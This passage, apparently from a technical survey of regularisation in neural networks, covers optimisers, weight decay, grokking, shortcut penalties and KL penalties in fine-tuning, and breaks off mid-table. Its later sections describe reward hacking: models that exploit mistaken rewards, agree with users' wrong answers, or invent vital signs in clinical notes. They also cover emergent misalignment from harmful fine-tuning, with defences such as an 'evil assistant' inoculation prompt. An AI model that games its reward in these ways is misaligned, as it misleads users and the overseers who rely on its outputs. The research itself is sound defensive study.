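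Muon also shows why an optimiser's speed is a poor guide to the solution it finds. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares the order in which optimisers learn features. In a two-layer network without activation functions, gradient descent from small initial weights learns the strongest pattern in the data first, then the next strongest, and a pattern of strength s takes time proportional to 1/s. Idealised Muon learns all the patterns at the same rate, and each takes time proportional to √s. For patterns of strengths 4 and 1, gradient descent takes a quarter as long to learn the strong one as the weak one, while Muon takes twice as long.

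To test how this affects shortcuts, Dragutinović and colleagues added a single bright pixel to each MNIST training image, whose position revealed the digit. They then tested the network on images where the pixel indicated the wrong digit. The network relied more on the handwriting when trained with SGD, and more on the pixel when trained with Muon. But when they made the pixel brighter, Muon resisted the shortcut better than SGD. The pixel was then the stronger feature, so SGD learned it first, while Muon learned the handwriting alongside it. A developer therefore needs to know how strong a shortcut is to tell which optimiser will resist it better.

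Learning everything at once can also keep a network from finding a rule that several tasks share. In one experiment, seven kinds of input each encoded the same four numbers differently, and a network had to map them to seven kinds of output. Training covered 14 of the 49 input-output pairings. Networks trained with SGD and with idealised Muon both fitted these perfectly, but only the SGD network worked on the other 35.

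Dragutinović and colleagues found something similar in a two-layer transformer that learned to count around a circle of eight numbers. They trained it on steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, then tested it on a step of −2. The model trained with SGD did almost as well on this step as on a step of 2, while the model trained with Muon did poorly.

The idealised Muon network in the seven-input task also had a higher-rank hidden layer than the SGD network. This is surprising because Shampoo gave Pascanu and colleagues lower-dimensional representations, and Shampoo without its memory of past gradients takes the same step as idealised Muon. The two groups measured different quantities on different tasks, so an optimiser's effect on rank may not carry over from one problem to another. Dragutinović and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to train large models stably with SGD, so developers can't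 simply return to it.

### Penalties on weights and weight decay

The two most common penalties on weights are

squared weights: loss + (λ/2) × (w₁² + w₂² + …)

absolute weights: loss + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

The squared penalty pulls each weight towards zero with a force of λw, which weakens as the weight shrinks. The absolute penalty pulls with a constant force of λ, so it can bring weights all the way to zero.

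In the two-weight model, suppose the loss is half the squared error. With the squared penalty, training minimises

½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)² + (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²)

If r is the error w₁ + 2w₂ − 5, the minimum satisfies r + λw₁ = 0 and 2r + λw₂ = 0. So w₂ = 2w₁, and substituting this into the first equation gives 5w₁ − 5 + λw₁ = 0. The solution is

(w₁, w₂) = (1, 2) × 5/(5 + λ)

The absolute penalty on the same loss gives (0, 2.5 − λ/4), until w₂ reaches zero at λ = 10.

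| λ | Squared penalty: prediction on (1, 2) | Squared penalty: prediction on (1, 0) | Absolute penalty: prediction on (1, 2) | Absolute penalty: prediction on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.90 | 0.98 | 4.95 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 0.83 | 4.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

At λ = 5, both models predict 2.5 on the training example instead of 5. The squared penalty has halved the responses to both a bare order, (1, 0), and a request that benefits the user. The ratio between these two responses stays 5 to 1 at every strength of the squared penalty. Strengthening the absolute penalty only worsens the fit.

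With SGD, adding a squared penalty to the loss is equivalent to weight decay, which multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, before the usual step against the gradient of the loss. With Adam, the two differ, because Adam divides the penalty's gradient for each weight by the recent size of that weight's overall gradient. If two equally large weights have gradients of around 10 and 0.1, the penalty shrinks the second about 100 times as fast as the first.

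AdamW avoids this by shrinking the weights in a separate operation. In the notation of Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, each step consists of

θ′ = θ − γ × m / (√v + ε)

new θ = θ′ − γλθ

where θ stands for the weights and γ for the step size. The shrinkage per step is γλ, so the same λ has less effect at a smaller step size. With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, weights that received no other updates would take about 23,000 steps to halve.

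Pulling weights towards zero can harm fine-tuning, because the starting weights contain what the model has already learned. *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (Whittle, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues, 2026) proves that in wide networks that learn features, a squared penalty changes which perfect fit training reaches, however small the penalty strength λ is. Penalising distance from the starting weights avoids this in linear models, but not in these networks, because training follows a curved path. The penalty measures distance in a straight line, so it can pull the weights in directions that leave the training predictions unchanged but alter predictions on other inputs. Whittle and colleagues suggest penalising the squared length of the path instead. Under exact gradient descent with vanishingly small steps, this penalty is equivalent to stopping early.

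### From memorising to a general rule

Weight decay can change the kind of solution a network uses long after it has fitted the training data, as in grokking. Researchers often study this by training a network on some of the p² possible sums modulo a prime number p and testing it on the rest. The network memorises the training sums long before its test accuracy rises.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) proposed an influential explanation in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. They suppose that two circuits, meaning groups of weights that produce an answer, compete in the network. One memorises the training examples and the other applies the general rule. The general circuit takes longer to learn but is more efficient, meaning that it gives the correct answer a higher score with weights of the same overall size. Once both exist, weight decay favours the general circuit because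 it lets the network keep its scores high with smaller weights.

For example, suppose memorising needs one unit of squared weight per training example, while the general rule needs 40 units however many examples there are. With 100 examples, the rule needs less squared weight than memorising, so weight decay moves the network towards the rule. With 20 examples, memorising needs less. In this example the two need equal amounts at 40 examples, the crossover point that Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size.

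The theory therefore predicts that a network can lose a general rule it has already learned. If the developer continues training on a dataset below the critical size, weight decay should push the network back towards memorising. Varma and colleagues observed this and named it "ungrokking". Near the critical size, they found networks that generalised late and only partly, as the theory also predicted. Both results are good evidence for the theory. The same weight decay can therefore favour a general rule or memorisation, depending on the amount of data.

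Newer experiments test whether the size of the weights causes the change from memorising to generalising. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), 14 of 20 runs had a clear delay between the two, and in all 14 the weights had shrunk by the time the network generalised. The size of the weights at memorisation did not predict how long generalisation would take, but networks whose weights shrank faster generalised sooner.

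Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested the cause directly. They first found the weight norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights) at which a small network normally generalises. They then trained the same network again and rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple ρ of that value. The network still generalised, but the time it took grew roughly as

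time ∝ e^(7.5ρ)

Holding the weight norm 10% higher therefore roughly doubled the time before the network generalised. An experimenter who stopped training early could easily conclude that large weights prevent generalisation, when they only delay it.

This is a preprint from a small independent group, and the result is narrower than its title suggests. The relation changed when the network contained layer normalisation, as most language models do, because rescaling the weights then has less effect on the output. Truong and colleagues also cite studies in which networks grokked without weight decay, even while their weights grew, so weight decay can bring about the change but isn't required.

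Architecture seems to matter less to grokking than earlier comparisons suggested. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) attributes most of the apparent gap between transformers and simpler networks to differences in the optimiser and regularisation. It also notes that strong enough weight decay can stop a network from memorising the training data at all.

Large language models usually see most of their pre-training data only once, so memorising is less of a concern. Developers use weight decay largely to keep training stable. Han and colleagues asked whether it affects how well a model learns from fine-tuning. They pre-trained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models of up to 4 billion weights with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on 12 tasks, including one safety task. Weight decay values above the usual 0.1 generally helped. On reasoning tasks, the best value they tried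 was 1.0 for models pre-trained on 20 tokens per weight and 0.3 for a model pre-trained on 140 tokens per weight.

That last model had the lowest pre-training loss at 0.1, so a developer choosing by pre-training loss would have picked a model that learned less from fine-tuning. A model that learns more from fine-tuning may respond better to safety training, but it may also be easier to fine-tune to be harmful.

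Weight decay also affects the path of training, and the effect depends on the architecture. Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, measured sharpness, the curvature of the loss in its most curved direction. During training, sharpness tends to rise to about 2/η, the limit above which steps of size η overshoot. With η = 0.02, the limit is 100. The simplest theory predicts that a weight decay of 0.02 lowers it to 99.98, but in a fully connected network sharpness settled at about 80. In convolutional networks, weight decay mainly reduced the swings around the limit. Lower sharpness does not protect against shortcuts, though. Scimeca and colleagues found that the loss tended to be flatter around solutions that used colour.

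### Penalties aimed at shortcuts

Discouraging memorisation may do nothing to discourage shortcuts, because a shortcut is often a general rule. A network that identifies waterbirds by the water behind them is applying such a rule, not recalling its training images. A penalty on weights will favour this rule if following it takes smaller weights than recognising the bird.

Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, argue that shortcuts usually need larger weights, so moderate weight decay should eventually move a network away from them. They tested this by training on CIFAR-10 photographs with coloured borders. The border colour matched the label in 95% of these images, and the test images had no borders.

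| Weight decay | Accuracy without borders |
|---|---|
| 0.001–0.01 | 58–69% |
| 0.05–0.3 | 55–58% |
| 0.5–1.0 | 26–44% |

These results fit poorly with the theory, because accuracy was highest with the weakest weight decay. The argument is also inconsistent. It requires shortcut solutions to have larger weights, but it also says that training finds shortcuts first partly because they have smaller weights. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds against misleading backgrounds, the weights shrank but the network did not switch to better features, although the theory predicted both.

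The number of exceptions in the training data mattered more. When the border matched the label in half of the training images, accuracy on images without borders was 78%. When it always matched, accuracy was 10%, which is no better than guessing.

Earlier work had combined a strong weight penalty with training that concentrates on the exceptions. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided the training data into groups, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Worst-group training instead aims to

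minimise the largest of the groups' average losses

Suppose one model has a loss of 0.1 on a group with 95% of the examples and 1.0 on a group with the other 5%. A second model has losses of 0.3 and 0.4 on the same groups. The first model is better under ordinary training, because its average loss is 0.145 compared with 0.305. The second is better under worst-group training, because its largest group loss is 0.4 compared with 1.0.

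Sagawa and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, where only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. They also trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs where blond men make up less than 1% of the training images. The strong penalty on squared weights had λ = 1 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA, compared with the usual 0.0001. The table gives test accuracy on the group where each model did worst.

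| Training | Weight penalty | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Usual | 60.0% | 41.1% |
| Worst-group | Usual | 76.9% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary | Strong | 21.3% | 37.8% |
| Worst-group | Strong | 84.6% | 86.7% |

With the usual penalty, the networks could memorise the exceptions, so the training loss was close to zero in every group and worst-group training had little to correct. The strong penalty prevented this memorisation. In ordinary training, that made results on the exceptions worse, because the network could keep its average loss low while getting them wrong. In worst-group training, the network had to learn features that also worked for the exceptions. Stopping training early had a similar effect to the strong penalty.

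Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Starvation*, looked for a penalty that would not need group labels during training. They started from the observation that a shortcut can prevent a network from learning other features. With the logistic loss, an example whose correct score is 0 contributes a gradient of size 0.5 with respect to that score. Once the shortcut has raised the score to 5, the gradient is only 0.007, so the example does little to teach the network anything else. Their method, spectral decoupling, penalises the network's output scores instead of its weights:

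loss + (λ/2) × (sum of squared output scores)

At λ = 0.1, for example, the penalised loss on each example is lowest when its correct score is about 1.6. Raising an easy example's score beyond that increases the loss. A network that relies on the shortcut alone can't reach that score on examples where the shortcut fails, so learning other features would lower its loss. But if the shortcut works for every training example, the network can reach that score on all of them without learning anything else.

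On CelebA, spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from about 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from about 95% to 92%. In *Spectral decoupling for training transferable neural networks in medical imaging*, Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2022) trained networks to detect prostate cancer in tissue slides and COVID-19 in chest X-rays, and spectral decoupling improved performance on data from outside sources by up to 9.5 percentage points.

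Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues later found a simpler alternative to worst-group training (*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, 2022). They gave each group equal influence by discarding examples from large groups or giving more weight to small ones. This matched the best specialised methods, trained faster and added no settings to tune. They also found that group labels matter more for choosing between trained models than for training them. So even a developer whose penalty needs no labels should collect some labelled exceptions to help set its strength.

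## Penalising distance from a trusted model during fine-tuning

A developer who fine-tunes a well-behaved model usually wants it to learn a new task and otherwise stay as it is. Weight penalties are a poor way to do this. Whittle and colleagues showed that even a penalty on distance from the starting weights can alter predictions on other inputs. Penalising changes in the model's outputs is more direct.

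The developer keeps a frozen copy of the trusted model, called the reference model, and adds a penalty that grows as the new model's output probabilities move away from the copy's. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a KL penalty as the most popular form of regularisation in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers train a reward model on people's judgements of answers, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

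### What the penalty does to each answer

For a given prompt, let q(y) be the probability that the reference model gives answer y, and p(y) the probability that the trained model does. Then

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) × log(p(y)/q(y))

where the sum runs over all possible answers and log is the natural logarithm. The divergence is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and positive otherwise. Suppose there are only two answers, a good one that the reference model gives 99% of the time and a bad one that it gives 1% of the time. If the trained model gives the bad answer 60% of the time, the divergence is 0.6 × log 60 + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.99), or about 2.1.

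If each answer has a reward r(y), training aims to maximise

Σ p(y) × r(y) − β × KL(p‖q)

where β is the penalty strength. To find the best p, define

p\*(y) = q(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes these probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β × log(p\*(y)/q(y)) + β × log Z. When we substitute this into the objective, the q's cancel and leave

β × log Z − β × KL(p‖p\*)

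Only the second term depends on p. Since a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, the maximum is at p = p\*. The best model therefore multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results. *GARDO* (2025), which applies the same penalty to image generators, writes this as a ratio between two answers:

p\*(bad)/p\*(good) = q(bad)/q(good) × exp((r(bad) − r(good))/β)

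Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives the bad answer a reward of 5 and the good answer 0. The reference model's odds of giving the bad answer are 1 to 99. At β = 1, training multiplies those odds by exp(5), or about 148. The odds become 148 to 99, so the trained model gives the bad answer about 60% of the time.

| β | Probability of the bad answer, mistaken reward 5 | Probability of the bad answer, mistaken reward 50 |
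|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Over 99.9% |
| 2 | 11% | Over 99.9% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 99.6% |
| 50 | 1.1% | 2.7% |

Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so a mistaken reward ten times as large needs a β ten times as large. β has to grow with the reward because the divergence has a maximum. A model that always gives the bad answer has a divergence of log 100, about 4.6, so at β = 5 the penalty is 23. That is more than a reward of 5 but much less than a reward of 50.

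Raising β to 50 brings the probability back to 2.7%, but it also holds back improvements, because the same formula applies when the reward is correct. A better answer that starts at 1% and deserves its reward of 5 would rise only to 1.1%. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a low β lets the model exploit errors in the reward, while a model trained with the penalty can come close to the best possible performance only if the reference model or the reward is already good enough.

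In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) applied the formula to a language model with 27 billion weights. The model answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong answer, and could choose only between the correct answer and the user's. Initially, it chose the wrong one 3.1% of the time. The reward came from a judge, which was the same model prompted to favour agreement with the user. Because there were only two possible answers, Dandapanthula and colleagues could calculate the optimum directly instead of training the model. With a penalty strength of 0.25, the error rate at the optimum rose to 37.7%.

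*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that a small divergence guarantees a low probability of exploiting the reward if the reference model also has a low probability of doing so. In the two-answer example, a divergence of at most 0.01 keeps the probability of the bad answer at or below about 2.7%. But if the reference model gave the bad answer 40% of the time, a model with zero divergence from it would too.

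### Rare answers with very large errors

A language model can give an enormous number of answers, and some very rare ones may have errors much larger than 50. In the two-answer example, the bad answer takes over roughly when its reward exceeds β × log(1/q), where q is its reference probability. So whether the penalty works depends on how large rewards can get as answers become rarer.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the rewards for the reference model's answers are heavy-tailed, some model has an average reward as high as we like and a divergence from the reference model as close to zero as we like. Rewards are heavy-tailed if the chance of a reward above x eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive number t.

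The proof builds such a model by raising the total probability of answers with reward above x to 10/x, while leaving the probabilities of most answers almost unchanged. The high-reward answers each earn more than x, so the average reward rises by about 10 or slightly more. The table shows the divergence this requires for a light-tailed distribution, where the reference model's chance of exceeding x is e^(−x), and a heavy-tailed one, where it is e^(−√x). The last column uses a different divergence, explained below.

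| Reward threshold x | New chance of exceeding x | KL, light tail | KL, heavy tail | Rényi divergence of order 2, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 9.7 | 0.67 | 5.4 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 | 0.26 | 22.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10.0 | 0.01 | 977 |

With the light tail, gaining the extra reward requires a divergence of about 10 at every threshold. With the heavy tail, the required divergence falls towards zero as the answers become rarer and more extreme. No value of β can fix this, because the model can always score higher by moving to a still more extreme answer. If the extreme rewards are errors, the answers may be no better on average than the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

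They also prove that weakening the penalty raises the true quality of the best model without limit, provided that the errors are independent of an answer's true quality, both are light-tailed, and true quality has no upper limit.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to find out which case applies. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, though the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Producing the best of these sequences 1% of the time would have required a divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

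This is evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in these two models, but it doesn't show that the penalty is safe. The reassuring theorem assumes that errors are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models violate this assumption. In earlier experiments, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that true quality falls when a model optimises a learned reward too hard, which should not happen if errors are independent and light-tailed. A reward model that takes texts of limited length also can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, because it has only finitely many possible inputs. The two-answer example has no heavy tail either, yet one large error was enough to make the penalty fail. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

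### Changing the divergence or the reward

A developer can choose a divergence that charges more for large increases in rare answers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose the Rényi divergence, which for order 2 is

log Σ p(y)²/q(y)

KL averages the logarithm of p/q, whereas this formula averages p/q before taking the logarithm, so a few answers with a very high ratio can dominate the result. In the table, the Rényi divergence grows as the answers become more extreme, while KL shrinks. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence also limits how far the average reward can rise, for a broad family of distributions that includes the heavy-tailed one in the table.

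The best model under this limit is also less extreme. For order 2, it drops answers whose reward is below a threshold and multiplies the reference probability of each remaining answer by how far its reward exceeds the threshold. Above the threshold, an answer's weight therefore grows linearly with its reward, not exponentially.

In experiments with language models, Zhang and colleagues found that Rényi penalties of higher order limited extreme rewards better than KL. They had to artificially make the rewards heavy-tailed or attack the reward model, since common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. The guarantee also covers only the mistaken reward and doesn't ensure that the answers are good.

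Another option is to correct the reward model itself. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains it to avoid overestimating unfamiliar answers. With an ordinary reward model, removing the KL penalty made the language model much worse. With the pessimistic one, the language model's win rate rose from 36.0% to 40.8% when the penalty was removed, even though its divergence from the reference model grew about tenfold, from 11.6 to 114. The reason to penalise distance from the reference model is therefore that the reward becomes less reliable further away, not that distance is harmful in itself.

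Dandapanthula and colleagues studied which answers a developer should check by hand before training. If the developer samples them from the reference model, rare mistakes seldom come up. In the trivia task, correcting the judge on 256 answers sampled this way left the error rate above 33%. The researchers instead sampled from a distribution based on the model that training against the flawed judge would produce, with extra weight on its less likely answers. Correcting the judge on 256 of these answers brought the error rate to 2.1%, below the original 3.1%.

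They found a similar difference when a small model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded complete notes, which encouraged the model to invent vital signs. A language model revised the judge's instructions using only eight labelled notes. When those eight notes came from the reference model, training raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8%. When they came from the other distribution, the share fell to 1.0%. The labels came from another language model, not from physicians.

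### When a narrow change spreads

Correcting the reward does not help when the training examples are harmful. Betley and colleagues (2025) were the first to report emergent misalignment. They found that a language model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) lists other kinds of training that produce it, including training on bad medical advice and even on unpopular aesthetic preferences, but argues that the harm is predictable from how closely a question resembles the training data.

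A model can fit a set of bad legal answers by giving bad advice only on legal questions or by giving bad advice on everything. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, report an explanation by Soligo and colleagues for why training tends to produce the second behaviour. General misalignment takes a smaller change in the weights than narrow misalignment and is a more stable solution.

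A model with two weights, g and d, illustrates the point about size. Its harmfulness is 2g + d on legal questions and 2g on all others, and both weights start at zero. The training examples require a harmfulness of 1 on legal questions, which takes a weight of 0.5 using g alone or 1 using d alone. Gradient descent changes g more because g has twice as much effect per unit of weight. It ends at g = 0.4 and d = 0.2, so harmfulness on all other questions rises to 0.8.

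Soligo and colleagues also found that a KL penalty suppresses emergent misalignment, but that a little further training without the penalty brings it back. In the two-weight model, suppose a penalty on other questions holds g at 0 while d reaches 0.8. If the developer then removes the penalty, training finishes at g = 0.08 and d = 0.84, and harmfulness on other questions rises from 0 to 0.16. The penalty kept the weights away from the broad solution, but the gradient still pointed towards it. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can apply the penalty every time, but one that releases a model's weights can't make later users keep it.

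### Five defences compared

Kaczér and colleagues (ICML 2026) studied the second kind of company, which wants to fine-tune a model on customers' data without making the model broadly harmful. They tested five defences that such a company could apply during training.

| Defence | Change to training | Setting in the main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Minimise loss + λ × KL divergence from the original model | λ = 0.1 |
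| LDIFS | Minimise loss + λ × ‖x − x₀‖², where x and x₀ are the internal states of the trained and original models | λ = 1 |
| Persona steering | Replace the internal state h at one layer with h + α × e, where e is a direction linked to "evil" answers | α = 5 |
| Inoculation prompting | Add the instruction "You are an evil, malicious assistant" | One fixed prompt |
| Interleaving | Mix harmless examples into the training data | 5% extra data |

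The company removes the steering or the instruction after training. The idea is that if either one already produces the bad trait during training, training will change the weights less towards producing it.

For interleaving, Kaczér and colleagues started with random harmless examples from WildGuardMix, a public dataset of requests and answers. They then looked for examples that a misaligned model would predict badly. They scored each one with

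score = (average loss of misaligned models − loss of aligned model) / (loss of aligned model + ε)

where ε is a small constant that keeps examples with an unusually low loss from dominating. An answer with a loss of 1 under the aligned model and 1.5 under the misaligned ones scores about 0.5. The misaligned models came from other domains than the one under test, because a company would not have seen the customer's data before. Many of the top-scoring answers were refusals, which made the trained model less coherent, so the final version filters them out.

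In their main experiments, Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights on four datasets of subtly harmful answers, covering code, law, medicine and security. They trained on 5,400 of the 6,000 harmful examples in each dataset, then asked the models eight general questions, each in three formats. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, rated every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

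The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to the general questions for the 7-billion-weight model. Before fine-tuning, the figure was 0.08%.

| Defence | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 25.3 | 19.8 | 26.3 |
| KL penalty | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| LDIFS | 3.6 | 26.8 | 20.2 | 24.4 |
| Persona steering | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | 1.9 | 16.5 | 9.8 | 17.9 |
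| Random safety data | 0.6 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Selected safety data | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

Fine-tuning on harmless legal answers led to only 0.3% misaligned answers, so the harm came from the content of the examples and not from fine-tuning itself. LDIFS, which penalises changes in the model's internal states, did almost nothing, and changing λ from 0.01 to 1 made little difference. Keeping output probabilities close to the original model's did work, so the choice of what to hold fixed mattered a great deal here, at least at these strengths.

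Kaczér and colleagues also measured how often the models gave harmful answers to new questions from the training domain. Here they counted a high rate as a success, because it shows that the model still learned the behaviour in the customer's data.

| Defence | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6 | 22.7 | 51.7 | 16.8 |
| KL penalty | 25.7 | 8.7 | 35.8 | 6.6 |
| LDIFS | 53.0 | 22.0 | 51.3 | 17.7 |
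| Persona steering | 51.3 | 3.9 | 29.7 | 6.2 |
| Inoculation prompting | 53.2 | 18.1 | 52.5 | 14.7 |
| Random safety data | 51.7 | 21.2 | 52.0 | 17.2 |
| Selected safety data | 52.8 | 21.7 | 52.4 | 18.2 |

The KL penalty and persona steering reduced the narrow behaviour along with the broad one, while safety data left the narrow behaviour almost unchanged. A likely reason is that Kaczér and colleagues computed the KL penalty on the customer's own examples, so it opposed what those examples taught, whereas the safety data covered other requests and did not directly train the model's legal answers.

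The KL penalty led to the fewest incoherent answers. After training on the legal data without a defence, 22.7% of answers to the general questions were incoherent, compared with 2.3% with the KL penalty, 5.7% with persona steering, 15.0% with selected safety data and 20.0% with random safety data.

Kaczér and colleagues conclude that selected safety data is the best defence overall. This is reasonable for the 7-billion-weight model if the customer's task matters as much as safety, but the results for the larger model are less clear. With 5% selected safety data, 7.9% of the larger model's general answers were misaligned after the medical training and 5.7% after the security training, compared with 2.5% and 2.9% with the KL penalty. Random safety data did slightly better than selected data on the legal and security datasets. Persona steering kept broad misalignment to 1.2% or less on all four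 datasets. Inoculation prompting worked much better than in the smaller model, reducing broad misalignment on the legal dataset from 40.8% to 4.5%. Raising the selected safety data to 50% reduced broad misalignment to below 0.5% on every dataset.

They also tried safety data in which the original model had written the answers itself. In the larger model, adding 20% of this data after the legal examples brought misaligned answers down to 0.2% and incoherent ones to 0.4%, while the model still learned most of the narrow behaviour. The same amount of selected data gave 0.3% and 6.9%. Training on the original model's own answers is closely related to a KL penalty. If q is the original model, the average loss on answers sampled from q is

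KL(q‖p) + a constant

so this data also penalises departures from the reference model, with p and q swapped, but on other people's requests instead of the customer's examples.

Every score in these comparisons comes from a single training run, so small differences between defences mean little. The KL penalty's figure for legal data is 2.2% in the main comparison and 3.0% in a separate test of penalty strengths, even though λ is 0.1 in both. Variation of this size can't explain the fall from 25.3%, but it could explain the gap between 2.2% for KL and 0.8% for selected safety data.

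### Setting the strength of the KL penalty

The separate test shows how much the best strength depends on the data. The table gives percentages of misaligned answers for the 7-billion-weight model.

| λ | Code: general questions | Code: new coding questions | Legal: general questions | Legal: new legal questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 51.6 | 25.3 | 22.7 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 52.5 | 23.5 | 22.1 |
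| 0.03 | 0.5 | 50.2 | 18.4 | 19.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 25.7 | 3.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

On the code data, λ = 0.03 removed most of the broad misalignment and kept almost all of the narrow behaviour. On the legal data, the same value left 18.4% of general answers misaligned, and Kaczér and colleagues found no value that removed the broad behaviour while keeping the narrow one. A company that set λ using the code data would have protected its model poorly against the legal data.

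The penalty can also block harmless learning. To test this, Kaczér and colleagues created OpSwap, an arithmetic task that changes what the operators mean. In its first altered version, + means multiply and × means add, so 4 + 2 is 8. The fine-tuned model has to give answers the original model learned to treat as wrong.

| Training | Usual operators | First alteration | Second alteration | Third alteration |
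|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 40.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| No defence | 37.0% | 30.0% | 34.3% | 37.7% |
| KL penalty | 48.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Persona steering | 36.8% | 34.9% | 31.8% | 39.2% |
| Selected safety data | 37.1% | 36.1% | 32.5% | 38.5% |

With the KL penalty at λ = 0.1, the model did not learn any of the altered versions, and its accuracy stayed exactly where it had been before fine-tuning. With the other defences, including LDIFS and inoculation prompting, the model learned about as well as it did with no defence.

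But an unfamiliar task doesn't have to conflict with the penalty. Kaczér and colleagues also trained the model to answer questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The model got none of the answers exactly right before fine-tuning, 41.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 44.6% after fine-tuning with the KL penalty. The answers are phrases from an accompanying text, so the original model may already have given them some probability, whereas in OpSwap it strongly favoured a different answer. They leave open how often real tasks resemble OpSwap.

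Persona steering raised the Faroese score to 48.8%, and the improvement was consistent over five runs. Inoculation prompting gave a smaller improvement that was also repeatable. Nobody knows why the scores improved. Steering may have reduced overfitting, or the result may be specific to this model and task.

Persona steering failed when Kaczér and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach a smaller, 3-billion-weight Qwen model to solve school maths problems. They ran each version three times and tested it on 100 problems. Without any defence, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7%. It reached 91.0% with inoculation prompting and 91.3% with random safety data, but fell to 38.3% with steering at α = 5. In reinforcement learning the model learns from its own attempts, and steering it towards "evil" answers can leave it with few good ones.

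A stronger KL penalty slowed learning more. Accuracy was 87.7% at a strength of 0.1, 78.3% at 0.3 and 61.3% at 1.0, which is lower than before training.

The extra computation is a minor concern. The KL penalty needs the original model's probabilities for each training example, but when fine-tuning adds a small set of new weights to a frozen model, the company can get them from one extra pass with the new weights switched off. Safety data adds training time in proportion to its amount. For 100 fine-tuning runs of a 7-billion-weight model, Kaczér and colleagues estimate that selecting the data takes about 0.7 hours on one graphics processor, compared with about 80 hours for the runs. Choosing the penalty's strength is harder, because the company has to test the model on both the customer's task and unrelated questions, and the best setting for one customer's data may fail on another's.

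## Penalising chosen internal features

In the arithmetic test, the KL penalty stopped the model from learning altered operators because it discouraged every change to the model's answers on the training examples. A penalty on a few internal features might interfere less with learning, since the model could still change in every other way, but the right features are hard to find.

For example, in the earlier model with weights g and d, harmfulness is 2g + d on legal questions and 2g on all others. The training examples require a harmfulness of 1 on legal questions. The developer can penalise the output on those examples, which gives the loss (2g + d − 1)² + (2g + d)², or penalise only g, which gives the loss (2g + d − 1)² + g².

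| Penalty | Final g | Final d | Harmfulness on legal questions | Harmfulness on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
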